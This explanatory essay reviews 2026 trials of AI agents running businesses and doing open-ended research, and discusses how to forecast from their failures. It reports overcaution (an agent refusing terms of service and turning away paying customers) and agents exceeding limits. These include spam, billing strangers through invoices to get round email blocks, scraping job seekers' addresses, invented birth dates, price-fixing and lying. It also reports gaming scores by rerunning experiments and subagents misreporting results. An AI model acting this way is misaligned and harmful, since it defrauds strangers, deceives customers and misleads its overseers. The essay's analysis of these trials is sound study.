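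Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reported in September on a larger trial held in August. Seven agents, each with a different model, had $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as they could, and this time they had to come up with the business themselves. They could use a Mac, a bank account, an email address, the payment service Stripe and a browser that could get past CAPTCHAs, which removed some of the incidental obstacles that have stopped other agents. Together the seven spent about $360 of their own money, and running the models cost another $2,800. Their only revenue was $5 that one agent had paid itself.

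Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the run. The one using a model called Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row, over half of the time it had. This looks like the early stopping seen on research-engineering tasks. Some waiting is normal in business, and a person who has written to fifty potential customers might also stop work until someone replies. But an agent with no customers and most of its money left had other things it could try. Nobody ran the same agents with sleep disabled, so it is unclear how much sleeping hurt their results. In Fulcrum Research's experiments, agents forced to use their budgets wasted them, which suggests that disabling sleep might not have helped much.

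A more immediate cause seems to be a lack of visitors, since the seven businesses together had only 11 genuine ones. A shop that sells to one visitor in 25 would still have a 64% chance of selling nothing to 11 people. The trial is therefore good evidence that these agents failed to attract visitors, but almost no evidence about whether their products would have sold.

The agents had sent 2,797 emails, mostly unwanted, but their paid advertisements had been displayed only 76 times. A clearer prompt or a larger budget might have led them to advertise more. It is also possible that they judged advertising badly and would have wasted the money. Bottleneck Labs also halted two of the agents after discovering what they were sending to strangers, so those two did not fail only because they lacked ideas. The group published full logs of the runs, so someone could at least check how the agents chose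 between email and advertising.

### Fifteen companies in 77 hours

In a December 2026 test, Andon Labs gave agents more money and stricter rules. According to *Make Me a Million-Bench*, each agent had to invent a business, sell to real customers and try to earn more than its rivals. Three models started five businesses each, and all fifteen lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Smallest and largest loss | Average loss |
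|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $18 and $254 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $95 and $503 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $130 and $311 | $256 |

The revenue figures and detailed rules come from Faisal (2026), *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Each business began on 30 November with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, a browser and email, and ran for 77 hours. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, and they had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get simply by asking a chatbot. The losses exclude the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

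Astra won the ranking without selling anything. It spent only $65 on advertising for each business. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on the businesses' behalf, and it interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. It also filed 21 requests for human help, although the rules allowed none. According to Andon Labs, Astra calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds Andon Labs' remark that this conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data.

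The conclusion was correct under the scoring used, because an agent that spent nothing for 77 hours would have finished with zero profit and beaten all fifteen businesses. A profit ranking over such a short period can't distinguish an agent that can't sell from one that chooses not to try. Astra's first place is therefore no evidence that it is good at business, though its lack of sales is only weak evidence that it is bad at it.

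Chance might also explain the lack of sales. If the losses are spending minus revenue, Fable spent about $1,711 and made one sale for every $156 it spent. At that rate, Astra's $325 of advertising would have brought in about two sales on average, with about a one in eight chance of none. The chance of no sales was probably somewhat lower, because some of Fable's spending must have gone on things other than advertising. Still, five cautious businesses over three days are too few to show that Astra's advertisements or websites were worse than Fable's.

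Fable's results are more informative. Faisal reports that all the sales came through Google advertisements, and that 1.7% of the clicks on Fable's led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Eleven sales at that rate imply roughly 650 clicks. Let $r$ be the share of clicks that end in a purchase, $g$ the average revenue per sale and $k$ the total spending per click. The businesses break even when

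$$r\,g=k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{k}{g}\approx\frac{\$2.64}{\$63.45}\approx 4.2\%.$$

With a typical conversion rate, Fable's five businesses would together have come close to breaking even. This estimate is rough because more sales would also have raised the cost of making and delivering the products. Some of the spending was probably one-time setup, so a longer trial might have broken even at a lower conversion rate.

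With only 11 sales, Fable's true conversion rate could plausibly be between 0.9% and 3%. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap from the typical 4%, but the model may not be the cause either. The typical rate presumably includes established shops with reviews and returning customers. A three-day-old shop run by people might convert no better than Fable's, but nobody tested this by having a group of people start businesses under the same rules.

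The lack of a human comparison matters even more for the main result. Most new businesses would struggle to recover their starting costs in 77 hours, whoever ran them. The timing also affected the test, because the market is unusual just before Christmas and several of the agents built businesses around it. According to Faisal, Andon Labs concluded that leading models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The first part is true of these three models under these rules, but showing that it's true in general would require a test long enough for a competent person to succeed.

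Twelve sales are an improvement on August, when Bottleneck Labs recorded none. Newer models may explain some of the improvement, but the ban on contacting strangers probably helped too, since it left advertising as the obvious way to find customers. The larger budget would have made advertising easier to afford, but the fifteen businesses spent only about $3,570 of their $15,000. The agents could have tried more advertisements or changed their products, but simply spending more would have increased the losses, since Fable earned back about 41 cents for each dollar it spent.

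The failures in these trials differ from those in 2025. The first shopkeeper had customers but lost money by charging them too little, whereas the later agents mostly struggled to find customers. The early mistakes haven't disappeared entirely, since Gemini 4 Neon readily promised customers things it did not yet have. The newer agents might also have made more of the old mistakes if they had had more customers.

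### What the agents were willing to do

Several agents behaved dishonestly or harmed people. In Bottleneck Labs' larger trial, an agent using Qwen 3.8 offered paid reviews of people's software code. When email services began to block its messages, it used Stripe's emailed invoices to reach people instead, sending strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. An agent using Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them advertisements for a CV-writing service. One recipient complained of getting about three messages a day.

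The agents in that trial showed ability that their lack of revenue doesn't reflect. The Qwen agent worked around a technical limit its own tools had run into, a kind of persistence that other agents lacked. The researchers were also partly responsible for the lack of revenue, because Bottleneck Labs rightly stopped the run and cancelled the invoices once people complained. If a few recipients had paid before then, the agent would have had the best financial result of the seven by billing people for work they never requested.

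In the simulated vending business, too, an agent's earnings are no guide to its conduct. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) shares a TechCrunch post reporting that Claude Opus 5 lied and colluded on its way to the best result so far. According to Distill Intelligence, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most runs but earned less than expected.

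An agent that refuses a step on principle can also look incapable. In the December test, Gemini 4 Neon completed tasks that the other models passed to a human, but it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do this because it would have been a false statement about identity. If that refusal left a form unfinished, a log would record a failed step, even though the model was able to type a date. Astra's refusal to accept terms of service is similar, except that a business owner might reasonably want an agent to accept them. Test designers have to decide which of these steps an agent should be able to pass to a person, because otherwise the more scrupulous agents will appear less capable.

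## Failures in open-ended research with ample resources

The business trials were so short that many people would have failed them too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026; first posted in July) gives better evidence of a real limit, because its agents had ample resources and expert judges. In the study's "shadow evaluation", an agent gets the central question of a good research paper that is not yet public, works on it for days and writes its own paper. The original authors then review the result as they would a conference submission.

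The method avoids some weaknesses of earlier tests. Most benchmarks of AI research ask an agent to improve a known score, so the agent never has to decide what would count as an answer. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but peer review is noisy. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the one that got in.

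### Two questions and six days

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, is whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second, from a group at the University of Toronto, concerns models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate without anyone noticing when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design a detector that warns when this happens and uses something specific to this kind of model.

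Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for rented GPUs (the chips that run such experiments), a virtual machine and access to the open web. It could start subagents, or further copies of the model, for side jobs. One subagent acted as a conference reviewer and saw only the finished paper. The agent could also consult three outside AI reviewing tools. The original authors helped set the computing budgets and wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

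People intervened three times, without supplying any research ideas. They patched a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked for a rewrite because the first drafts were nearly unreadable.

Apart from the OpenClaw bug, the agents handled the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented GPU machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. No agent got stuck in errors it could not resolve, though nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question beforehand about likely mishaps had expected this.

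The reviews were harsh. The lead reviewers were David Africa for the personality paper and Viet Nguyen for the detector paper.

| Criterion | Personality paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
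| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The collaborators' median estimate had been a 30% chance of a weak accept or better. The reviewers did praise some of the work. The literature reviews impressed them, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early ideas. Africa was also interested in a minor finding, that training a model to adopt the style of a misaligned one did not make it misbehave more broadly.

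### Five ways the research went wrong

The team read the logs and identified five patterns. One was poor judgement about what a publishable result requires. The detector agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen agreed from experience that those signals don't work, but called the general conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy.

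Some arithmetic shows how little a small negative experiment can establish. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and a small experiment would detect a true effect 30% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. These figures are invented. After a negative result, the probability that the hypothesis is true is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.7}{0.5\times 0.7+0.5\times 0.95}\approx 0.42.$$

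The agents dropped promising hypotheses on evidence of roughly this kind.

The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Their internal reviewer never accepted a draft, and the detector paper went through ten rounds of revision that each ended in a "Weak Reject". In the paper's final internal review, the reviewer raised almost the same objection as Nguyen, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not rule out a better one. The agent mostly answered such objections by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. Africa noticed that the hypotheses in the personality run also became narrower and duller as the agent discarded each one.

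A third pattern was a failure to start over. The detector agent ruled out all six approaches it considered within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it committed to writing a paper about why the detector couldn't work and never changed course. It could have given the question to subagents that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but it rarely used them that way. The instructions may have contributed, since they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had none worth writing.

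The agents also managed their resources poorly. The personality agent used just over a third of its model budget and the detector agent about 40%, although both could check their spending at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Finally, the agents stopped following instructions as the runs went on. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and a comparison of three methods. It got modest positive results with the first method, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The team had set a 48-hour minimum but allowed a subagent to waive it, so the scaffold was partly responsible. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

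These patterns overlap, and the study's coauthors disagree about their cause. Some see a lack of creativity or judgement. Others think the agents stuck to their early conclusions. Dishonesty does not seem to be the problem, because the agents gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

### A second model in a different scaffold

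A hidden fault in OpenClaw or a weakness of Opus 4.8 could have spoiled both runs, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, with the same budget and time. If the agent stopped early, a program had another copy of the model review the paper, then sent the agent back to work with the comments.

This agent spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went to testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. The agent again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and produced no new contribution, and its figures were badly formatted. It did find a real dataset whose contents had shifted over time or place, an improvement on the first agent, which had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

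The check makes a simple OpenClaw fault a less likely explanation, but it covers only one question and one run. The team reports no score from the original authors for this paper, and it was looking for failures it had already named. It also gave the second agent nearly all the same written instructions, so a flaw in them could have affected every run. Running out of money is also a different failure from leaving it unspent, even if poor planning caused both.

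### Objections and replies

Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that succeeded on 78% of such questions would still have a 5% chance of failing on both. The argument therefore depends more on how far the papers fell short and what the logs contain than on the number of failures. Kirgis and colleagues reply that detailed expert grading limits the sample size, and that the same patterns appeared in two pilot runs. The pilots used the same two questions and the same model with its reasoning switched off, so they add little independent evidence.

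The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Africa wrote that the agent's paper missed the point of the original, in a side comment that Africa would have left out of a normal review. The reviewers also coauthored the evaluation, and one member of its core team, Stephan Rabanser, helped write the original detector paper. The team replies that the papers were unambiguously poor, and it has released the reviews and invited other experts to judge the personality paper. The agents' AI reviewers, which had no answers of their own, raised many of the same problems.

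A human comparison would have helped more. Another research group could have spent six days on the same questions, and the same authors could have graded the result. The original authors worked for much longer and used far more GPU time, so nobody knows what score competent researchers would have earned in six days.

The objection about the scaffold has some force because OpenClaw and the team's instructions determined much of the planning, including when to explore, when to seek reviews and when to write. The OpenClaw bug also forced the agent to restart with a short summary 14 times in the detector run and five times in the personality run. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered, because the two papers were similarly poor. But the run with more restarts got the lower score, and two runs are too few to settle the question.

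The team's better reply is that an older Claude model in a similar OpenClaw setup had built an iPhone app and got it into the App Store. A scaffold that can support that work is unlikely to be useless for research, though research may need different support. The team had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after the pilots. Fable made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none seemed to fix the main problems.

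Others still expect a better scaffold to help. Before the experiment, eleven of the twelve collaborators answered "yes" or "maybe" when asked whether a stronger scaffold could have fixed a failure to reach even a moderate standard. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, one expert thought a scaffold with tighter constraints would solve part of the problem.

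The core team's views are another possible source of bias. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for their position on self-improving AI. According to the paper, they doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They recruited coauthors with different views and want future core teams to include people who disagree with them.

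### What the unspent money means

Kirgis and colleagues cite the unspent budget as evidence that a lack of resources didn't cause the failure. A critic can cite the same fact as evidence of poor elicitation, since METR's guidelines class giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure. Let $B$ be the unspent budget, $E$ the hypothesis that the agent could have done the research with better elicitation, and $J$ the hypothesis that it lacked the necessary judgement. Then

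$$\frac{P(E\mid B)}{P(J\mid B)}=\frac{P(B\mid E)}{P(B\mid J)}\times\frac{P(E)}{P(J)}.$$

An agent that needs prompting to continue will stop early, and so will one that can't tell a weak paper from a strong one. The first ratio on the right is therefore close to 1, and the unspent money barely changes the odds between these two explanations.

The agents' use of extra time is more informative. When they got another 24 hours, the personality agent spent nine hours testing a new method on three GPUs, and the method clearly failed. The detector agent revised its paper, got another "Weak Reject" from its own reviewer and finished with 59% of its budget left. Together with the Codex run, which spent its whole budget, these results favour the explanation that the agents lacked judgement.

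The extra day does not rule out the other explanation, because both agents began it with the history and commitments they already had. In Fulcrum Research's experiments on effort, the best results came from fresh agents that inherited earlier findings. The unspent money could have paid for several such agents. If one of them had written a paper that Africa or Nguyen would accept, the case for a real limit would have been much weaker. More thinking helped somewhat, since the pilots without reasoning had produced worse literature reviews and much worse prose, but the main failures remained when reasoning was on.

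### Four attempts with older models

Comparison with an earlier study shows roughly which problems have faded. *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, January 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a paper. Six agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro handled stages such as forming hypotheses and planning experiments, while Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote the code and the papers.

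Three of the four attempts failed, one while running the experiments and two when the results came in. Much of the trouble was in the engineering. The agents installed outdated software despite instructions to look for the latest version. In one project, the agent had to combine two published techniques, but training hit platform limits after 1% of its steps, so the agent switched to a simpler standard method that left out the idea it was meant to test. Agents also announced success when the results were plainly meaningless.

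The fourth attempt produced a paper showing why a plausible method of detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) doesn't work. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers gave it a borderline accept. So an AI-written paper with a negative result can get through review, at least at an experimental venue. But people had helped more than in the shadow evaluation. They made the final choice of ideas after consulting researchers who had written earlier papers, stopped most of the failing experiments, and edited the text with Claude to tone down its claims.

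Opus 4.8 had little of this engineering trouble, although the projects and scaffolds differed too much for a clean comparison. In both studies, agents designed experiments poorly and followed their instructions less closely as a long run went on. The earlier agents overclaimed, whereas the later ones hedged so heavily that Africa found it hard to tell what they had done.

### When the answer can be checked

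Results in mathematics have been far better. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore made progress on about one in eleven, mostly without elaborate scaffolding.

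Finding such proofs takes new ideas and usually means abandoning approaches that fail, so it is hard to argue from the shadow evaluation that language models in general can't be creative or recover from dead ends. The OpenAI model is also newer than Opus 4.8 and probably much stronger, which may explain part of the difference.

But each problem was precisely stated, and mathematicians had already thought it worth asking. The roughly 3,600 problems without progress used computing time but did not affect the successes. A proof is also either right or wrong, and other people or a program can check it. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. No equivalent test would reveal a dull question or a badly chosen set of traits in a paper on language models' personalities.

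An invented example shows how much a check is worth. Suppose one in twenty of an agent's ideas is good. With a perfect check, the agent can keep generating ideas until one passes. If it has only its own judgement, which accepts 80% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones, the share of accepted ideas that are good is

$$\frac{0.05\times 0.8}{0.05\times 0.8+0.95\times 0.3}\approx 0.12.$$

About seven in eight of the ideas it pursues will then be bad, even though it is just as good at producing ideas as before.

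However, agents can still fail at research tasks that have a measurable score. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave an agent using GPT-5 the data and baseline methods from five published papers, but withheld each paper's new method. The agent beat the baselines in only 1 of 15 evaluations. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye report a similar result with stronger models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique, gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours, and compared the results with a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gains after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable achieved none.

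Both agents reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their logs show that they knew they were doing this. A noisy score is therefore a weaker check than a proof. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result needs some caution.

Owen and Bye also cast doubt on the idea that agents can do the engineering and lack only judgement. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training, yet neither matched its results. Fable 5.1 began to implement the paper's technique but gave up after several bad experiments. According to OpenAI figures reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the company's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running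 models.

The main evidence against a general lack of research judgement comes from Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*. In this benchmark of eight AI research tasks, the model under test designs experiments and interprets the results while a separate, fixed agent writes the code. If $K_{\text{expert}}$ is the experimental computing that a human expert needs to reach a certain score, and $K_{\text{model}}$ is what the model needs, the model's compute multiplier is

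$$m=\frac{K_{\text{expert}}}{K_{\text{model}}}.$$

On *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) relative to a demanding standard, the best of at least two experts' attempts at each task. Opus 4.8's weaknesses in the shadow evaluation included designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Opus 5.5 may be better at both. But *TasteVal* also sets the research problem and scores the result, so it would not detect an inability to decide what is worth finding out.

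*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Ordinary office work also remains difficult for models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested them on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, including planning research projects, and the best two scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newest leading models, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

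Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their experiment with more papers, newer models and better scaffolds, but no follow-up seems to have appeared by early December 2026. They also suggest that open-ended work could become more like mathematics if AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, because developers could then train models against the reviewers' verdicts. The internal reviewers in the study rejected every draft, but both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether they would have accepted good ones. Giving them a mixture of strong and weak papers by human researchers would be an easy way to test this.

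## Forecasts built on what agents failed to do

The reviewers in the shadow evaluation rejected both of the agents' papers, although the agents had days to work and thousands of dollars to spend. The failure is evidence about Claude Opus 4.8, but it doesn't by itself support a forecast that AI won't do good research for years.

### From a failed test to a date

A forecaster who concludes that a task is years away because agents failed at it must make four assumptions. The first two are that the failure came from the model rather than its setup, and that the model is close to the best available. The other two are that the model fell well short, and that models are improving slowly relative to the remaining gap. Weak scaffolds, small budgets and publication delays often undermine the first two assumptions, while the last two get less attention.

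A pass rate doesn't show how close the failures came. An agent that gets nineteen of twenty steps right may score zero, just like one that gets none right. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, report partial scores as well. Their benchmark, led by the University of California, Berkeley, consists of work that professionals had already done in their jobs, such as designing a machined part or preparing a legal filing. On the easiest of its three tiers, OpenAI's Codex scaffold with GPT-5.5 earned full marks on 38.1% of the tasks and an average score of 64.7%. It must therefore have averaged about 43% on the tasks it failed, which means it partly completed many of them.

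On the hardest tier, the same agent passed no tasks and averaged 11.2%. This looks like a much larger shortfall, although the grading exaggerates it somewhat. Many tasks have a basic requirement, such as a file that opens without errors, and an agent that misses it gets zero for the whole task. Sun and colleagues also describe the tiers partly by how well current agents do on them, so a near-zero pass rate on the hardest tier is partly a result of how they chose it.

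A forecaster needs comparable results from at least two dates to estimate a rate of improvement. A public demonstration, however well graded, usually provides results from only one.

### An elicitation gap in months

METR's time horizons are a series of such results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A forecaster can use a rate like this to express an elicitation gap as a delay.

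Let $H_0$ be the best models' horizon today, $d$ the doubling time in months and $H^*$ the horizon that some future task requires. If the trend continues, models reach $H^*$ after

$$t^*=d\,\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

months. Now suppose the tester used a weak setup that divides the measured horizon by $g$. The forecaster starts from $H_0/g$ and gets

$$d\,\log_2\frac{g\,H^*}{H_0}=t^*+d\,\log_2 g,$$

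so the forecast is late by $d\log_2 g$ months. For example, going from a horizon of 27 hours to one of 216 hours takes three doublings, or 10.8 months. A tester whose scaffold halves the measured horizon to 13.5 hours would predict four doublings, or 14.4 months.

| Measured horizon is too low by a factor of | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
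| 1.5 | 2.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 4 | 7.2 months | 14 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 23 months |

The 7-month column uses METR's older estimate of the doubling time. The faster models improve, the less time they take to close a given gap. Even a tenfold gap wouldn't make a task that agents could do now look a decade away, so a forecast that is off by a decade must contain some other error as well.

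Measured gains from giving agents more tokens or a different scaffold vary widely. When AISI gave agents a larger token budget, their estimated time horizon on hacking tasks rose about sevenfold, which would equal ten months of progress at the pace METR measured. METR tested Claude Code and Codex and found no gain over its simpler scaffolds.

### Where the conversion fails

The formula assumes that $d$ stays constant, but it has shortened. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. As of November 2026, it is about 110 days. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (early 2026) predicted that the pace would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. By November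 it had not slowed, as a 110-day doubling time still meant a tenfold increase per year.

An outdated doubling time $d$ can distort a forecast as much as a bad scaffold can. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to about seven hours by November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours, nearly four times as long. They used new and harder tasks, so the comparison is rough.

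The gap $g$ may change too. AISI's trend for hacking was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which means that the small budget hid more of each new model's ability. If the weak setup shows a doubling time of $d_1$ and the true one is $d_2$, the forecast is late by

$$d_1\log_2 g+(d_1-d_2)\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}.$$

Suppose the true doubling time is 3.6 months, but a forecast based on the weak setup uses 5.8 months and starts from half the real horizon. For a task that needs four more doublings, the forecast is late by more than 14 months. It would be late by only 3.6 months if the doubling time were correct and only the horizon were wrong. The error from the doubling time grows with each additional doubling the task needs.

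The horizon itself is also uncertain, even when the setup is good. METR estimates a task's difficulty from how long people take to complete it, and those times come from few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about 4.3 months of progress. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, or one to two months. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time itself.

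The choice of tasks can shift the estimate further. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to a separate set of machine-learning tasks and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, fairly similar to METR's. But it gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of nearly 38 hours, while METR estimates about 12. At the current pace, that gap equals almost six months of progress, and it has nothing to do with elicitation.

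The conversion also works only if tasks that take people longer are harder for models. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, tested this on freelance projects and found that models' success did not fall as the projects got longer. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Running a shop or answering a research question also has no obvious length. So a forecaster can't convert the effect of Project Vend's weak tools into a number of months, and can say only that the tools could have made the result look like an older model's.

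Forecasters also cannot safely apply a software doubling time to work that needs judgement. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but that improvement has no established doubling time to use in the formula.

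### The dispute over untapped capability

People disagree about how large $g$ is for today's models. In an online forum debate after the release of GPT-5, Gabriel Alfour argued that developers were leaving much of their models' ability untapped as they raced to build the next one. Alfour co-founded Torchbearer Community, a group that prepares people to raise AI safety with politicians, and had studied open models at the company Conjecture. Alfour pointed out that when GPT-3 came out, nobody knew about most of the abilities it was later found to have. If the same is true of current models, safety rules that apply once a model shows a certain ability may take effect too late.

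Older research gave the argument some support. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds, and found that most improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Further training for a particular use typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

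Developers have since built many of those techniques into their models and products, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to what remains. One participant made roughly this point in reply, and thought the reserve had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4 because reinforcement learning had brought out most of the easily reached abilities. The participant guessed that spending far more on each run, perhaps as much as a human worker's wages or several times that, might give results that would otherwise arrive 6 to 12 months later, but expected the cost to make this somewhat impractical. At the 2025 pace, 6 to 12 months corresponds to a $g$ of between about 2.5 and 6.5.

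A more sceptical participant asked Alfour for a concrete task that current models failed but could do with better elicitation. In this person's experience, models failed at difficult bugs and unfamiliar code because their thinking was shallow. A detailed prompt written for one task could help, but then a person had done part of the work. Alfour answered that being unable to name an example today is weak evidence, because people will know much more about using these models in three years. That is reasonable, but the same argument would apply equally to a model with no untapped capability.

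Another participant proposed a better test, taking the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier and seeing whether maximum elicitation could bring them up to the current level. The results so far are mixed. OpenAI's memory features greatly improved its models' performance on ARC-AGI-3, while METR's 2024 scaffolds helped much less than OpenAI's further training had.

The participants also disagreed about the public experiments. One argued that poor elicitation largely explained the failures in simulated vending and in AI Village, where several agents use computers to pursue goals in public. Claude made such errors much less often in Claude Code, which Anthropic had put far more effort into than anyone had put into a vending machine. Anthropic had blamed missing scaffolding for many of the shop's mistakes.

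Another participant replied that models are worse at operating a computer through its screen than at writing code. If so, one would expect more errors in AI Village however good its scaffold was, and the comparison with Claude Code is weak evidence. The first participant agreed that computer use was harder, partly because screens are an awkward and inefficient way to give a model information, but still expected a tenfold or larger increase in effort to close much of the gap.

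The two sides mean different things by elicitation. If it includes further training on computer use, the optimist may well be right, but a developer who does that training has arguably made a new model. A forecaster predicting what someone could do with today's model next week should count only scaffolds, prompts and budgets. One predicting what next year's models will do should count the training too, but not as part of $g$, because the trend in time horizons already includes it.

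Later results give the reply some support. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model made roughly three times as much difference as the choice of scaffold, at least among well-built scaffolds. In the same scaffold, 14 models scored between 4.3% and 21.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 13.2% in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, another commercial scaffold. The threefold ratio depends on which models they tested, and including weak ones makes the choice of model look more important. Extra spending did not reliably improve results. On the easiest tier, two agents each passed 34.3% of the tasks, though one spent $953 and the other $23.

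Sun and colleagues also sorted the failures of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code by cause. About three-quarters involved misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they attribute to a lack of professional knowledge. About a third of the public tasks were meant for graphical software, but agents mostly wrote scripts instead. An agent that doesn't use the right program when it is available might improve with a firmer prompt or with training in the program, but the scores don't show which would help.

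### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

The freelance projects come from the Remote Labor Index, probably the clearest case of a very low score that soon went out of date. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built it from real commissions in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, using the standard of a client deciding whether to accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

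When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six projects. In July 2026, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported an increase to 16.1%, which the developers later revised slightly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, according to Anthropic figures reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

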